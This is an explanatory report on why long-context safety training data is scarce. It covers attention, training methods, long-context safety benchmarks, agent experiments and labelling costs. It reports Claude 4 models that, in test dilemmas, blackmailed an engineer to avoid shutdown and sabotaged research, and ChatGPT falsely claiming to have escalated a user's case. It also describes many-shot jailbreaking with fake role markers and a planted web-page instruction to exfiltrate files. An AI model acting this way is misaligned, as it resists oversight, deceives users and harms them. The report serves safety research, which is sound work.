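# Why safety training data for long-context language models is scarce, and how scarcity shapes which defences can be built

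## Long contexts, safety training and what a training example contains

A large language model is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Developers train these models in stages, and in the later ones they use examples of good behaviour to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, answer harmless ones and disregard instructions that carry no authority. Most of these examples are short, perhaps a question of a few sentences and an answer of a few paragraphs, but models now accept inputs as long as several novels. Long examples exist, but work on them is recent. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented what they believed to be the first training dataset for safety in long contexts.

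A developer needs long examples both to build a defence and to test it. Defences differ greatly in how many they need for each purpose. When long examples are scarce, this difference largely determines which defences are practical.

### Tokens, windows and attention

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be single characters, whole words or pieces of long words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token, and 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to *Context windows*, Anthropic's page for developers building on its Claude models, this limit covers the user's latest message, all earlier messages, standing instructions, documents, images, tool descriptions and tool results. It also covers the text the model is generating, including any reasoning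 it writes before its answer.

According to Google's *Long context*, early models could process 8,000 tokens, and later ones 32,000 or 128,000. The leading models of 2026 take about a million, which Google equates to roughly eight average-length English novels or 50,000 lines of code. Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.2 a window of 1 million tokens, with up to 128,000 tokens of output per request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives 1 million in and 64,000 out. Among models with downloadable weights, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* belongs to a family that accepts up to 256,000.

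A model with a large context window may not use every part of it equally well. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows. Google reports that accuracy can reach 99% when a model has to find one fact in a long text, but is lower when it has to find several.

The mechanism that connects distant parts of the context is attention. In each layer of the model, every token has three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The model compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to and including i, and converts the scores into weights:

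w(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key vector. The weights for each token sum to one, and the model uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values, which it passes to the next layer. A sentence 30,000 tokens back can therefore directly affect the next word, but it shares a fixed total weight with everything in between. Some designs restrict certain layers to nearby tokens to save computation.

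Attention also lets a model learn a task from its input without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the standard example, in which a model sees English words paired with their French translations and then translates the next English word. Long context windows let a model learn from much more material. Google describes a Gemini model that received a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a dictionary and about 400 parallel sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

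The same ability can work against safety training. Anil and colleagues identified many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges where an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a harmful question of their own. With enough examples, the model continues the pattern, and a larger context window has room for more of them. Ackerman and Panickssery report that the effect appeared in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, and that the likelihood of the harmful answer rose with the number of examples along a power law.

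### How developers train safe behaviour

A model first learns to predict the next token on a huge body of text, which makes it fluent but does little to make it safe. Developers then train it further on conversations, in which special tokens mark who is speaking. Ackerman and Panickssery describe what the model learns about each role. System messages contain the deployer's instructions, which the model learns to treat as authoritative. User messages and tool results, such as the text of a web page, come from outside and may contain anything, including harmful requests. Assistant messages are the model's own and are the part training tries to improve.

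Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct method. The developer supplies a context x and a good answer y, and training adjusts the parameters to make y more probable, token by token, by minimising

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

The sum normally includes only the assistant's tokens. In their many-shot examples, Ackerman and Panickssery computed it on the last reply, where the assistant stops following the bad pattern and refuses. If the context is 40,000 tokens and the refusal is 300, the model must process 40,300 tokens to learn from 300.

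Preference training replaces the single good answer with a ranking. People, or another model, compare two answers A and B to the same context x. In a common version, the developer fits a reward model r that scores each answer, so that the probability of preferring A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))). The developer then trains the answering model to produce answers that score well. Other versions skip the reward model and train directly on the ranked pairs. Either way, ranking the answers requires knowing what is in x.

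Reinforcement learning with a grader spares developers the work of writing good answers. The model produces several attempts, a grader scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a fixed program or a language model given a written policy. The developer still needs realistic contexts and a grader that can assess them accurately. A grader that misses the decisive paragraph on page 60 will consistently reward the wrong behaviour.

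Safety training is usually one of several defences. OpenAI states that it trained GPT-6 Astra to respect safety and security boundaries and also deployed automated checks to block harmful responses. A check that relies on a classifier also needs training examples, but simpler ones. Each consists of a context, sometimes a response, and a label of safe or unsafe.

### Four kinds of long material

In the simplest case, the context is one or more documents followed by a question, and a complete training example contains the documents, the question and a safe response. Huang and colleagues sort these examples by whether the harm lies in the question alone (as when a misleading question follows harmless reference material), in one passage of an otherwise harmless text, or throughout the context. Their test set shows that a simple safe-or-unsafe label can lose information. Each test question typically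 offers four answers, which represent misunderstanding the task, failing to find the relevant passage, replying unsafely while showing awareness of the danger, and replying safely and relevantly. A label that records only whether the model refused would count a refusal as a success even if the model had not found the relevant passage and refused by luck.

In a long conversation, the harm can lie in the combination of turns. A user may ask how a type of lock works, later what time a neighbour leaves for work, and later still which tools make little noise. A reviewer would not object to any one of these turns alone, so the training example has to contain every turn in order, with its role, and ideally a note of where the assistant should have changed course. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that, on those plans, Claude summarises earlier messages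 when a conversation nears the limit so that the chat can continue. The model then answers from the summary. If the summary omits an early remark about the neighbour, a helpful reply may be reasonable given the context the model received but harmful given the whole exchange. A faithful example must preserve that context, and a reviewer may also need the original conversation.

An agent transcript records a model using tools to run a search or a command, reading the result and choosing the next step, sometimes hundreds of times. Harm can come from a tool result, such as a web page with a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. It can also come from the model's own action, even when the text contains no alarming words. Deleting a database can be routine maintenance or a disaster depending on what the user authorised, and that authorisation may be in the system message at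 the start of the transcript. A complete example therefore needs the permissions, the tool descriptions, the task, every call with its result, and a judgement on the actions. Such examples are also hard to correct. If a developer replaces a bad command at step 40 with a good one, the recorded results from step 41 onwards still reflect the bad command.

With long reasoning, the length is in the output, and a one-line request can lead to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before the answer. Output limits are rising. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a news report on the launch of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, gives a maximum output of 1,048,576 tokens, within a window that input, reasoning and answer share. A training example must contain the request, the reasoning and the answer, with separate judgements on the last two. A model might work out how to make a poison in its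 reasoning and then politely refuse, or plan to mislead the user and then give a reply that looks harmless. It might also discuss the poison only to recognise the danger, which is what its developers want, but a label based on the topic would penalise it. Reasoning can also become input for later turns. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the context by default on its recent models.

### One request under three labels

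Suppose a user gives a model a 50,000-token folder of letters and legal papers, then asks for a short, friendly note telling Maria that the user will drop by on Saturday. The request is harmless on its own, but the right response depends on a passage 30,000 tokens earlier.

| What stands in the folder | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Maria writes that she would be glad of a visit | Write the note |
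| A court order forbids the user to contact or approach Maria | Decline, mention the order and suggest going through a lawyer |
| The same order, and 10,000 tokens later a ruling that lifts it | Write the note; a refusal would be an over-refusal, the rejection of a harmless request |

The last 2,000 tokens are identical in all three cases. A classifier that reads only those tokens must label all three the same way, so it will get at least one wrong however well it is trained. A method that searches for the single most alarming passage also fails on the third case, because the order is still there and only the later ruling cancels it.

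Trimming can make such an example's label wrong without anyone noticing. Huang and colleagues tested models at 32,000 tokens and cut the middle out of longer samples to fit. In the folder above, that cut would remove everything between about the 16,000th and the 34,000th token, including the court order at the 20,000th. The example would still be labelled as one the model should refuse. Testing with it would then count a sensible answer as wrong, and training on it would teach the model to refuse friendly notes.

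### Three shortages

Long texts on unsafe topics, labels for long texts, and adversarial cases are all scarce, and having more of one does not provide the others.

Even the raw text is hard to find. Huang and colleagues had the most difficulty finding wholly harmful contexts, which they attributed to internet security regulations and censorship. They used crime fiction and joined-together harmful dialogues instead. Only one of the eight tasks in their training set uses wholly harmful contexts, while five place the harm in the question. Crime fiction is an imperfect substitute because a novel about a fraud differs from real fraudsters' message logs in vocabulary, layout and purpose, and a model may learn those differences instead of the harm.

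A developer with millions of stored agent transcripts has plenty of long text but may not know which transcripts contain a harmful action. Someone has to read them carefully, because a reader who skims Maria's folder will get the answer wrong. Huang and colleagues had two doctoral students check 350 of their 17,000 training examples, about 2%, for whether the question and answer fitted the context. The students' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.88 for wholly harmful contexts and 0.77 for those with a harmful passage inside harmless text. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, but one would expect this difference if buried passages are harder to judge.

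Adversarial examples are inputs written to make a model or classifier fail, and ordinary unsafe text is a poor substitute for them. Whether an input is adversarial depends on the defence it has to get past. For example, the company hosting a model can strip role markers from user messages so that an attacker's invented exchanges no longer pass for real turns. The attacker can respond with made-up markers that look plausible, so Ackerman and Panickssery trained and tested on both kinds of attack. A collection of attacks therefore becomes outdated as defences change. In a long context, the attacker also chooses where among hundreds of thousands of tokens to put the harmful passage and what to surround it with, and each choice adds to the cases a test set would have to cover.

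## How far safety learned on short text carries over to long text

If a model that learned to behave safely on short text behaved just as safely on long text, the shortage of long examples would matter much less, because developers would need them only for testing. Developers can check this directly by giving a model the same request twice, once alone and once with a long document, and comparing the answers.

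### The same request with and without a document

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 16 models. The benchmark is separate from Huang and colleagues' training set of the same name. Each of its 1,543 cases pairs a web text on a sensitive subject with a request meant to draw out an unsafe answer, such as a summary of ways to obtain personal information for illegal use. The texts average 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. The model answers freely. One instance of GPT-4o mini then lists the risks in the request, a second summarises the text, and a third uses both to decide whether the answer is safe.

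All 16 models scored lower with the text than without it. The table lists eight of them. Its last column is calculated from the published scores, as explained below.

| Model | Safe, request alone | Safe, with text, in both orderings | Expected from two independent tries at the first rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
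| Gemini-1.5-pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

These models are now old, and their scores are little guide to how safe a current model is. Whether a good score on short requests predicts a good score on long ones is a more lasting question. It mostly did among the eight closed models, whose two rankings are nearly the same, but not among the eight open ones. Llama-3.1-8B came second on short requests and seventh on long ones, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from first to fourth. A developer who chose an open model by its safety score on short requests could have ended up with one of the least safe for work on documents.

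### How much of the fall comes from the scoring

The safety scores with and without the text are measured differently. The model answers each request once without the text but twice with it, once with the request before the text and once with the request after. Lu and colleagues count a case with the text as safe only if both answers are safe, which would lower the score even if the text had no effect.

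Llama-3.1-8B answered 74.2% of requests safely when given the request alone, but only 13.4% safely in both orderings. The requirement to be safe in both orderings cannot explain the whole fall. If the model were safe 74.2% of the time in each ordering and the results were independent, it would be safe in both in 55.1% of cases. The lowest possible share at that rate is 48.4%, which occurs when the two orderings never fail on the same request. In general, if a and b are the shares answered safely in each ordering, the share safe in both is at least a + b − 1. Since that share was 13.4%, the average of a and b is at most 56.7%, which is at least 17.5 points below the rate for the request alone.

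Some other models do much less badly by the same calculation. Claude-3.5-haiku fell by 12.2 points, and the second try would account for about nine of those if the tries were independent. Mixtral's long score is almost exactly what two independent tries would produce. The tries are probably not independent, though, because a request that goes wrong in one ordering is likely to go wrong in the other. This overlap raises the expected score above a × b, so the last column of the table is better read as a low estimate of what a model unaffected by the text would score. Most of the models score below even that estimate.

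The short score may also overstate the model's safety. Annotators wrote each request to go with a particular text, and a request to summarise or rewrite something makes little sense without that text. Asking for the missing document is a safe response, but it doesn't show that the model can judge whether a request is harmful.

The judge is a smaller worry. It matched the correct label on 92% of a hand-built test set of 500 samples. That fell to 89.6% when the researchers removed the instance that summarises the text, which they also did when scoring requests without a text. Errors of that size could distort a 12-point difference but could not create a 60-point one.

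Safety also varied widely by task. Averaged over all models, the long safety rate was 46.3% for question answering but below 30% for writing new content, brainstorming, summarising and rewriting. A plausible explanation for the low rates in summarising and rewriting is that models process these tasks as work on someone else's text and take less account of its purpose.

### Subject matter and length

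A long document on fraud differs from a short request in both length and subject. Lu and colleagues ran two smaller experiments to separate the effects of the two, using two GPT-4o models and two Llama-3.1 models.

The first experiment used 400 cases and presented each request in four forms: alone, with random words, with a text from a different category of harm, and with its original text. For any given request, the three kinds of text were the same length. All four models were least safe with the original text, while random words and unrelated texts had similar effects. For the Llama models, the differences between the three kinds of text were fairly small, so much of the loss of safety seems to have come from the presence of any long text. The GPT-4o models were more sensitive to what the text was about.

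The second experiment varied the length of the text. The researchers took 200 cases with texts of more than 8,000 words, cut each text into 100-word paragraphs, and had GPT-4o mini score every paragraph for its relevance to the harmful topic. They then built texts of increasing length, starting with the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The safety of the GPT-4o models dropped sharply between no text and 500 words, then barely changed.

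This design adds the most relevant paragraphs first, so the average relevance falls as the text gets longer. The Llama models still got worse, which makes their result more striking.

The two patterns call for different training data. The weakness in the GPT-4o models appears at 500 words, so a developer could study it and perhaps train against it with examples of about a page, if they contained realistic material on harmful subjects. Training against the Llama pattern requires long examples, although the surrounding text could apparently be almost anything. Both results cover texts of up to only 8,000 words, about 1% of a million-token window.

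### Agents and 200,000 tokens of filler

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested agents instead of models that answer a single question. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent a harmful task with several steps and a set of simulated tools, such as a search engine or a program that posts on social media. The benchmark also has harmless versions of the tasks. The researchers added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of filler, and in one case 800,000, then measured how often the agent refused and how much of the task it completed. In the main experiment, the filler was random tokens placed after the task.

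Refusals moved in different directions in different models:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without filler and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it.
- Grok 4 Fast began at about 80% and fell. Hadeliya and colleagues give about 10% at 200,000 tokens in their abstract, but write in their results that the rate halved, which would mean about 40%.
- GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout.
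- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of filler, then more often as it approached the limit of its 128,000-token window.

The first of these is not evidence of improved safety. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and at 800,000 tokens its refusals declined again while its performance kept getting worse. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of these refusals. An agent that has lost track of its task may well produce a reply that a judge mistakes for a refusal.

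Grok 4 Fast completed none of the harmless tasks by 200,000 tokens, despite an advertised context window of 2 million. An agent in that state does little harm whether or not it refuses. An agent that stops refusing while it can still do the work is more dangerous, and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a mild form of this. With up to 50,000 tokens of filler, it completed more harmful tasks, which the researchers tentatively attribute to a dip in refusals, while its performance on harmless tasks held up well. As developers make models better at long tasks, incompetence will prevent less of the harm that follows when a model fails to refuse.

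For the two models tested with filler in both positions, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance declined faster when the filler came after the task than when it came before. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models handle attention across a very large gap badly because it is uncommon in training. Real agents often face this arrangement, since the user's task usually appears near the start and tool results accumulate after it. The kind of filler also affected GPT-4.1-nano, which performed best with unrelated fiction and worst with a collection of other task descriptions. A real transcript may resemble the worst condition more than the best, because it is full of earlier instructions and half-finished subtasks.

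The study is small. The researchers used only the easiest version of each task, with a hint and step-by-step instructions, and AgentHarm's public test set has 44 distinct tasks, so each one is worth more than two percentage points. They reached three of the four models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and could not rule out that providers' own safety filters affected the results. They did not test GPT-5 on harmless tasks with more than 10,000 tokens of filler, partly because of cost. GPT-5's steady refusal of harmful tasks is the best evidence in the study that safe behaviour can persist in very long contexts, but without the harmless tasks one cannot tell whether it also began to over-refuse.

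A larger test would take a lot of computation. Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 5% of cases at a short length and 10% at a long one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 435 cases at each length. If the long cases are 200,000 tokens each, they total 87 million tokens of input per model, even if the agent reads its context only once, and agents normally take many steps. Using the same tasks at every length reduces the number of cases somewhat. Even developers who never train on long examples have to process this much input to run the test.

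### Long conversations with real users

Filler experiments are artificial, but OpenAI can observe ordinary use by hundreds of millions of people. In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

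OpenAI's statement is credible because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness in its own product. But it gives no conversation lengths or failure rates, so it is hard to use for anything more precise. It also does not separate the effect of length from the effect of what fills a long conversation. A user in distress may return to the same subject many times, push back against earlier answers and build up a relationship with the assistant, none of which happens when a text is lengthened with random tokens.

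Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%. According to OpenAI's figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the updated model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The weakness can therefore be reduced, at least in one area where a company concentrated a great deal of expert attention. These results do not establish how reliable the model is for other kinds of harm.

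In a later post about GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported tests of short summaries that give the model safety-relevant context. Safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Gains that large mean the model had been missing a good deal without the summaries. OpenAI still calls recognizing risk that emerges over time a difficult, long-term challenge.

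Current figures would most naturally appear in the system cards that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 handled single-turn harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models and multi-turn conversations about as well as Mythos 5. It refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks at rates comparable to recent models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise describes multi-turn behaviour as in line with Opus 4.8, although the answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable.

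These results give no sign that newer models are getting worse in conversation. But they compare different models, and testing whether safety carries over to long text requires comparing the same model at different text lengths. A conversation of several turns can also be short. The Fable 5.1 card's table of contents lists "Long context" only among the capability tests.

### Training that does carry over

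The strongest case for transfer comes from a study that was not about length. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly as agents in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this mainly to a gap in the safety training. The vast majority of that training was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chatting but was not enough for agents. Having identified this failure of transfer, the study examines what kind of training would do better.

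The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios structured like the test. They had Claude generate the scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, totalling 30 million tokens, or about 3,000 per transcript. For Claude Sonnet 4, the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers changed the responses so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

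They then matched that last result with just 3 million tokens of a quite different kind of data, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. The assistant in these examples has no tools and takes no action, yet the training changed how the model behaved when it had tools and a temptation to misbehave. It also produced better results on a broader automated audit than training on the imitation tests had. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

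In a further experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions, which the model never needed, and more varied system prompts to chat environments for reinforcement learning, but kept the users' requests the same. Behaviour on the agent tests improved faster than with the plain versions. This suggests that developers short of data may not need complete examples of every situation and can get some of the benefit from superficial variety.

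None of this shows that safety learned on short text carries over to long text. Kutasov and colleagues compare kinds of training data and do not report results for the same dilemma at several context lengths. Their result makes it more plausible that a well-taught principle would still hold in a long transcript, since going from giving advice to acting as an agent seems at least as large a change as going from 3,000 tokens to 30,000. The experiments used older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers saw improvements when they applied the methods to later production models, but say they lack systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

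Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, is less optimistic about transfer in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of research plans, and narrow contexts are not necessarily short ones. It is also broadly compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues. Their most natural approach, training on cases like the test, fixed the behaviour on the test but did not improve results on the wider audit. Their advice dataset did much better, but they arrived at it after trying many variants, and they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

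Even safety training that generalises well affects only how a model responds to what it has noticed. In the earlier example of the note to Maria, a model might judge court orders very well and still write the note because it did not use the order 30,000 tokens back. Training on better advice about ethical dilemmas would not fix that, but improving the model's long-context ability might, and a developer can train that ability on harmless documents, which are plentiful. The steady decline of the Llama models as the context filled with less relevant text, and the agents that failed at harmless and harmful tasks together, both look at least partly like failures of this kind. The GPT-4o models' sudden drop at 500 words does not, because a passage is hard to overlook in a one-page text.

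## What a long safety example costs to find, label and train on

A developer can use harmless documents to teach a model to read its whole context, but teaching it to judge what it finds there requires long texts that contain something to judge. Someone has to find those texts and work out the right response to each, and then the developer has to pay for the computation to train on them.

### Finding long harmful text

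Researchers have published several large collections of real conversations with chatbots. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations that people held with 25 models on a free website. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations from links that users of five chatbots had made public.

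Most of these conversations are short. In the table, a turn is one user message with its reply, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

| Collection | Turns per conversation | Tokens per user message | Tokens per reply | Tokens per conversation, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.0 | 70 | 215 | 570 |
| WildChat, first release | 2.5 | 296 | 441 | 1,900 |
| WildChat, enlarged to 3.2 million conversations | 1.6 | 1,993 | 520 | 4,000 |
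| ShareChat | 4.6 | 135 | 1,115 | 5,800 |

Few conversations are much longer than average. In the first release of WildChat, 3.7% of conversations went beyond ten turns. At its average of about 740 tokens per turn, an eleven-turn conversation would have only about 8,000 tokens, and reaching 131,072 would take nearly 180 turns. User messages in the enlarged version are much longer and vary enormously in length, probably because some people paste in whole documents.

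The harmful conversations are also mostly sexual. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 54,427 of the million conversations that Zheng and colleagues released, 33,968 of them for sexual content and only 863 for self-harm. If 3.7% of those 863 ran past ten turns, the same share as in WildChat, the collection would contain about 32 flagged self-harm conversations of that length. There are probably more, because Zheng and colleagues found that the classifier had missed many harmful conversations, but someone would have to read the unflagged ones to find them.

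AI companies hold far larger logs but are reluctant to publish them, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to competition and the proprietary nature of the data. Privacy is another obstacle, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and few expect a stranger to read it. Even people who agree to share conversations choose which ones. The moderation classifier flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, where people posted the links themselves, and about 6% in WildChat.

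Zhao and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details before publishing. Removing names can ruin a safety example. In the folder of letters about Maria, the right response depends on whether the person in the court order is the person who will receive the note, and nobody can tell if every name has been replaced with the same blank. Giving each person a consistent false name would solve that problem, but it protects people less well in a long document, because the remaining details add up and may fit only one person.

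The law also limits which examples developers can collect and use. European data protection law specially protects information about health and sex life, which covers much of what people write in a crisis. A developer generally needs explicit consent, or another specific legal ground, to use it. In Britain, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be a crime, although academic research counts as a legal excuse.

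Developers of ordinary benchmarks can leave out difficult material. For *LongBench Pro*, a test of general long-context ability, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reviewers remove private, copyrighted and otherwise non-compliant documents. The same review would remove much of the material a safety dataset needs.

The remaining source is the open web. Lu and colleagues told their workers to search for keywords such as "money laundering" and choose texts of more than 3,000 words from sources like Wikipedia, news sites and research papers. One of these texts is a study of 76 Dutch court rulings on the finances of the cocaine trade, which a worker paired with a request to list ways of taking part in that trade. Texts like this are about crime but not written by criminals, which is also the weakness of the crime fiction that Huang and colleagues used.

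### What it takes to obtain a real case

In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed one real case in full. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, spent several weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT, which convinced him that the fate of the world depended on him. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Nolan (2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Adler obtained the transcripts because a *New York Times* reporter who had written about Brooks introduced the two, and Brooks gave permission.

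Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading-rate studies. At that speed, reading Brooks's transcripts once takes 70 hours. The transcripts come to about 1.3 million tokens, so a developer with a million-token window would have to cut them to use them as a single example.

Labelling them also required information that a labeller could not get from reading them. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT claimed to have escalated the conversation within OpenAI and marked it for human review as a serious incident. A labeller might well have approved of that reply. Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, believed that ChatGPT could not do this, but found its insistence so convincing that he wrote to the company to check. OpenAI confirmed that the claim was false.

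Adler also reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A company that runs such tools on its logs can find similar conversations far more easily than an outsider, who depends on volunteers.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) relied on volunteers for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. With ethics board approval, they ran a survey from September 2025 to January 2026, advertised it publicly and worked with a support group for people harmed by chatbots. They got usable logs from 19 people.

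Those logs contain 391,562 messages but few independent cases. Half of the 4,761 conversations have 14 messages or fewer, so a single conversation used as a training example could leave out most of what led up to it. The collection was already ageing when it appeared, since 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Moore and colleagues urge companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

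### The price of reading

Lu and colleagues employed 46 annotators in China at about $8.50 an hour. After finding a text, an annotator wrote three requests that might draw out an unsafe answer, each for a different type of task. The researchers kept the request most likely to succeed, then removed cases where the text, request and keyword did not fit together. This meant discarding at least two of every three requests. The researchers say the method's cost makes it hard to scale.

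Combining their hourly rate with Brysbaert's reading speed gives a minimum price for labelling a text by hand.

| Text | Words | Time to read once | Cost at $8.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short request | 50 | 13 seconds | 3 cents |
| An average text in Lu and colleagues' benchmark | 5,424 | 23 minutes | $3.23 |
| 40,900 tokens | 30,700 | 2.1 hours | $18 |
| 1 million tokens | 750,000 | 53 hours | $446 |

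The third row matches the average length in Huang and colleagues' training set. Reading all 17,000 of its examples once would cost about $310,000, compared with about $500 for the same number of short requests. A large AI company could easily afford that, but most university groups could not. The work would also take about 36,500 hours, or about 20 years for one full-time reader. The $310,000 estimate assumes general annotators paid $8.50 an hour. If lawyers or psychiatrists had to read the texts at, say, $100 an hour, a single reading would cost more than $3.6 million.

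A reliable label takes more than one reading. To test their automatic evaluator, Lu and colleagues had three workers label each model response as safe or unsafe. The workers' labels were consistent about 82% of the time, and the researchers reviewed the remaining cases themselves. Three readings per example would raise the cost of labelling the 17,000 examples to over $900,000, not including the cost of settling disagreements.

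Agreement can be much worse when the label has to identify a place in the text. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students read long transcripts of agents that had failed at a task and picked the step that caused the failure. When two students labelled the same transcript, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of comparisons their choices were more than 20 steps apart, even though they had model-written summaries to help them navigate. The transcripts show ordinary failures, not attacks or harmful acts, but a developer who wants to teach an agent where it should have stopped needs the same kind of label.

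Meta's developers noted in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) that long legal and scientific documents are difficult to annotate, even for skilled people. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they called human annotation of long examples "largely impractical" because reading them is so tedious and slow. They relied mainly on examples that earlier Llama models had written. To create questions about documents, they split each document into passages of 8,000 tokens, had a model write questions and answers about a random passage, and then trained on those with the whole document attached.

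This works for most factual questions because the rest of the document rarely changes the answer, but it can easily change a safety label. A model given only the 8,000 tokens around the court order protecting Maria would miss the later ruling that lifts the order and would label the friendly note unsafe.

### Labels written by models

The usual way to save human labour is to have a model draft the labels and people check them. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, judged manual annotation alone "prohibitively expensive" for its 1,794 transcripts, which contained more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted each annotation with supporting evidence, and then two people read the complete transcript and decided every label. Their agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, though some of it may come from starting with the same draft. The method also saves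 limited labour, since both people still read every transcript in full.

Chen and colleagues divided the work similarly. They used models to draft questions and answers about documents of up to 256,000 tokens, with an explanation of how each answer was reached so that human checkers could follow the reasoning. In a later audit of 300 samples, 97.3% of the answers were fully correct.

Safety labels are harder to check from a quoted passage. If a model labels a text unsafe and quotes the passage responsible, a person can go straight to that passage, though something elsewhere in the text may still overturn the label. A safe label has no such passage, so the person has to read the whole text to be sure. Since most real text is harmless, most labels need this full reading.

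Moore and colleagues could not check every message for 28 behaviours themselves, so they had a Gemini model label the messages. The model saw only the message being labelled and the three before it, which kept the job manageable but hid anything that depended on earlier events. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human labellers 77.9% of the time. Two of the researchers then checked every message the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones.

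Lu and colleagues built an evaluator from three instances of GPT-4o mini. The instance that judges the answer works from the other two instances' notes on the request and the text, not from the full text, so it can't take the court order into account if the notes leave it out.

On the 500 test cases, half of them safe and half unsafe, evaluators that used a single model still scored lower than this arrangement:

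| Evaluator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.0% |
| ShieldLM-14B | 87.0% |
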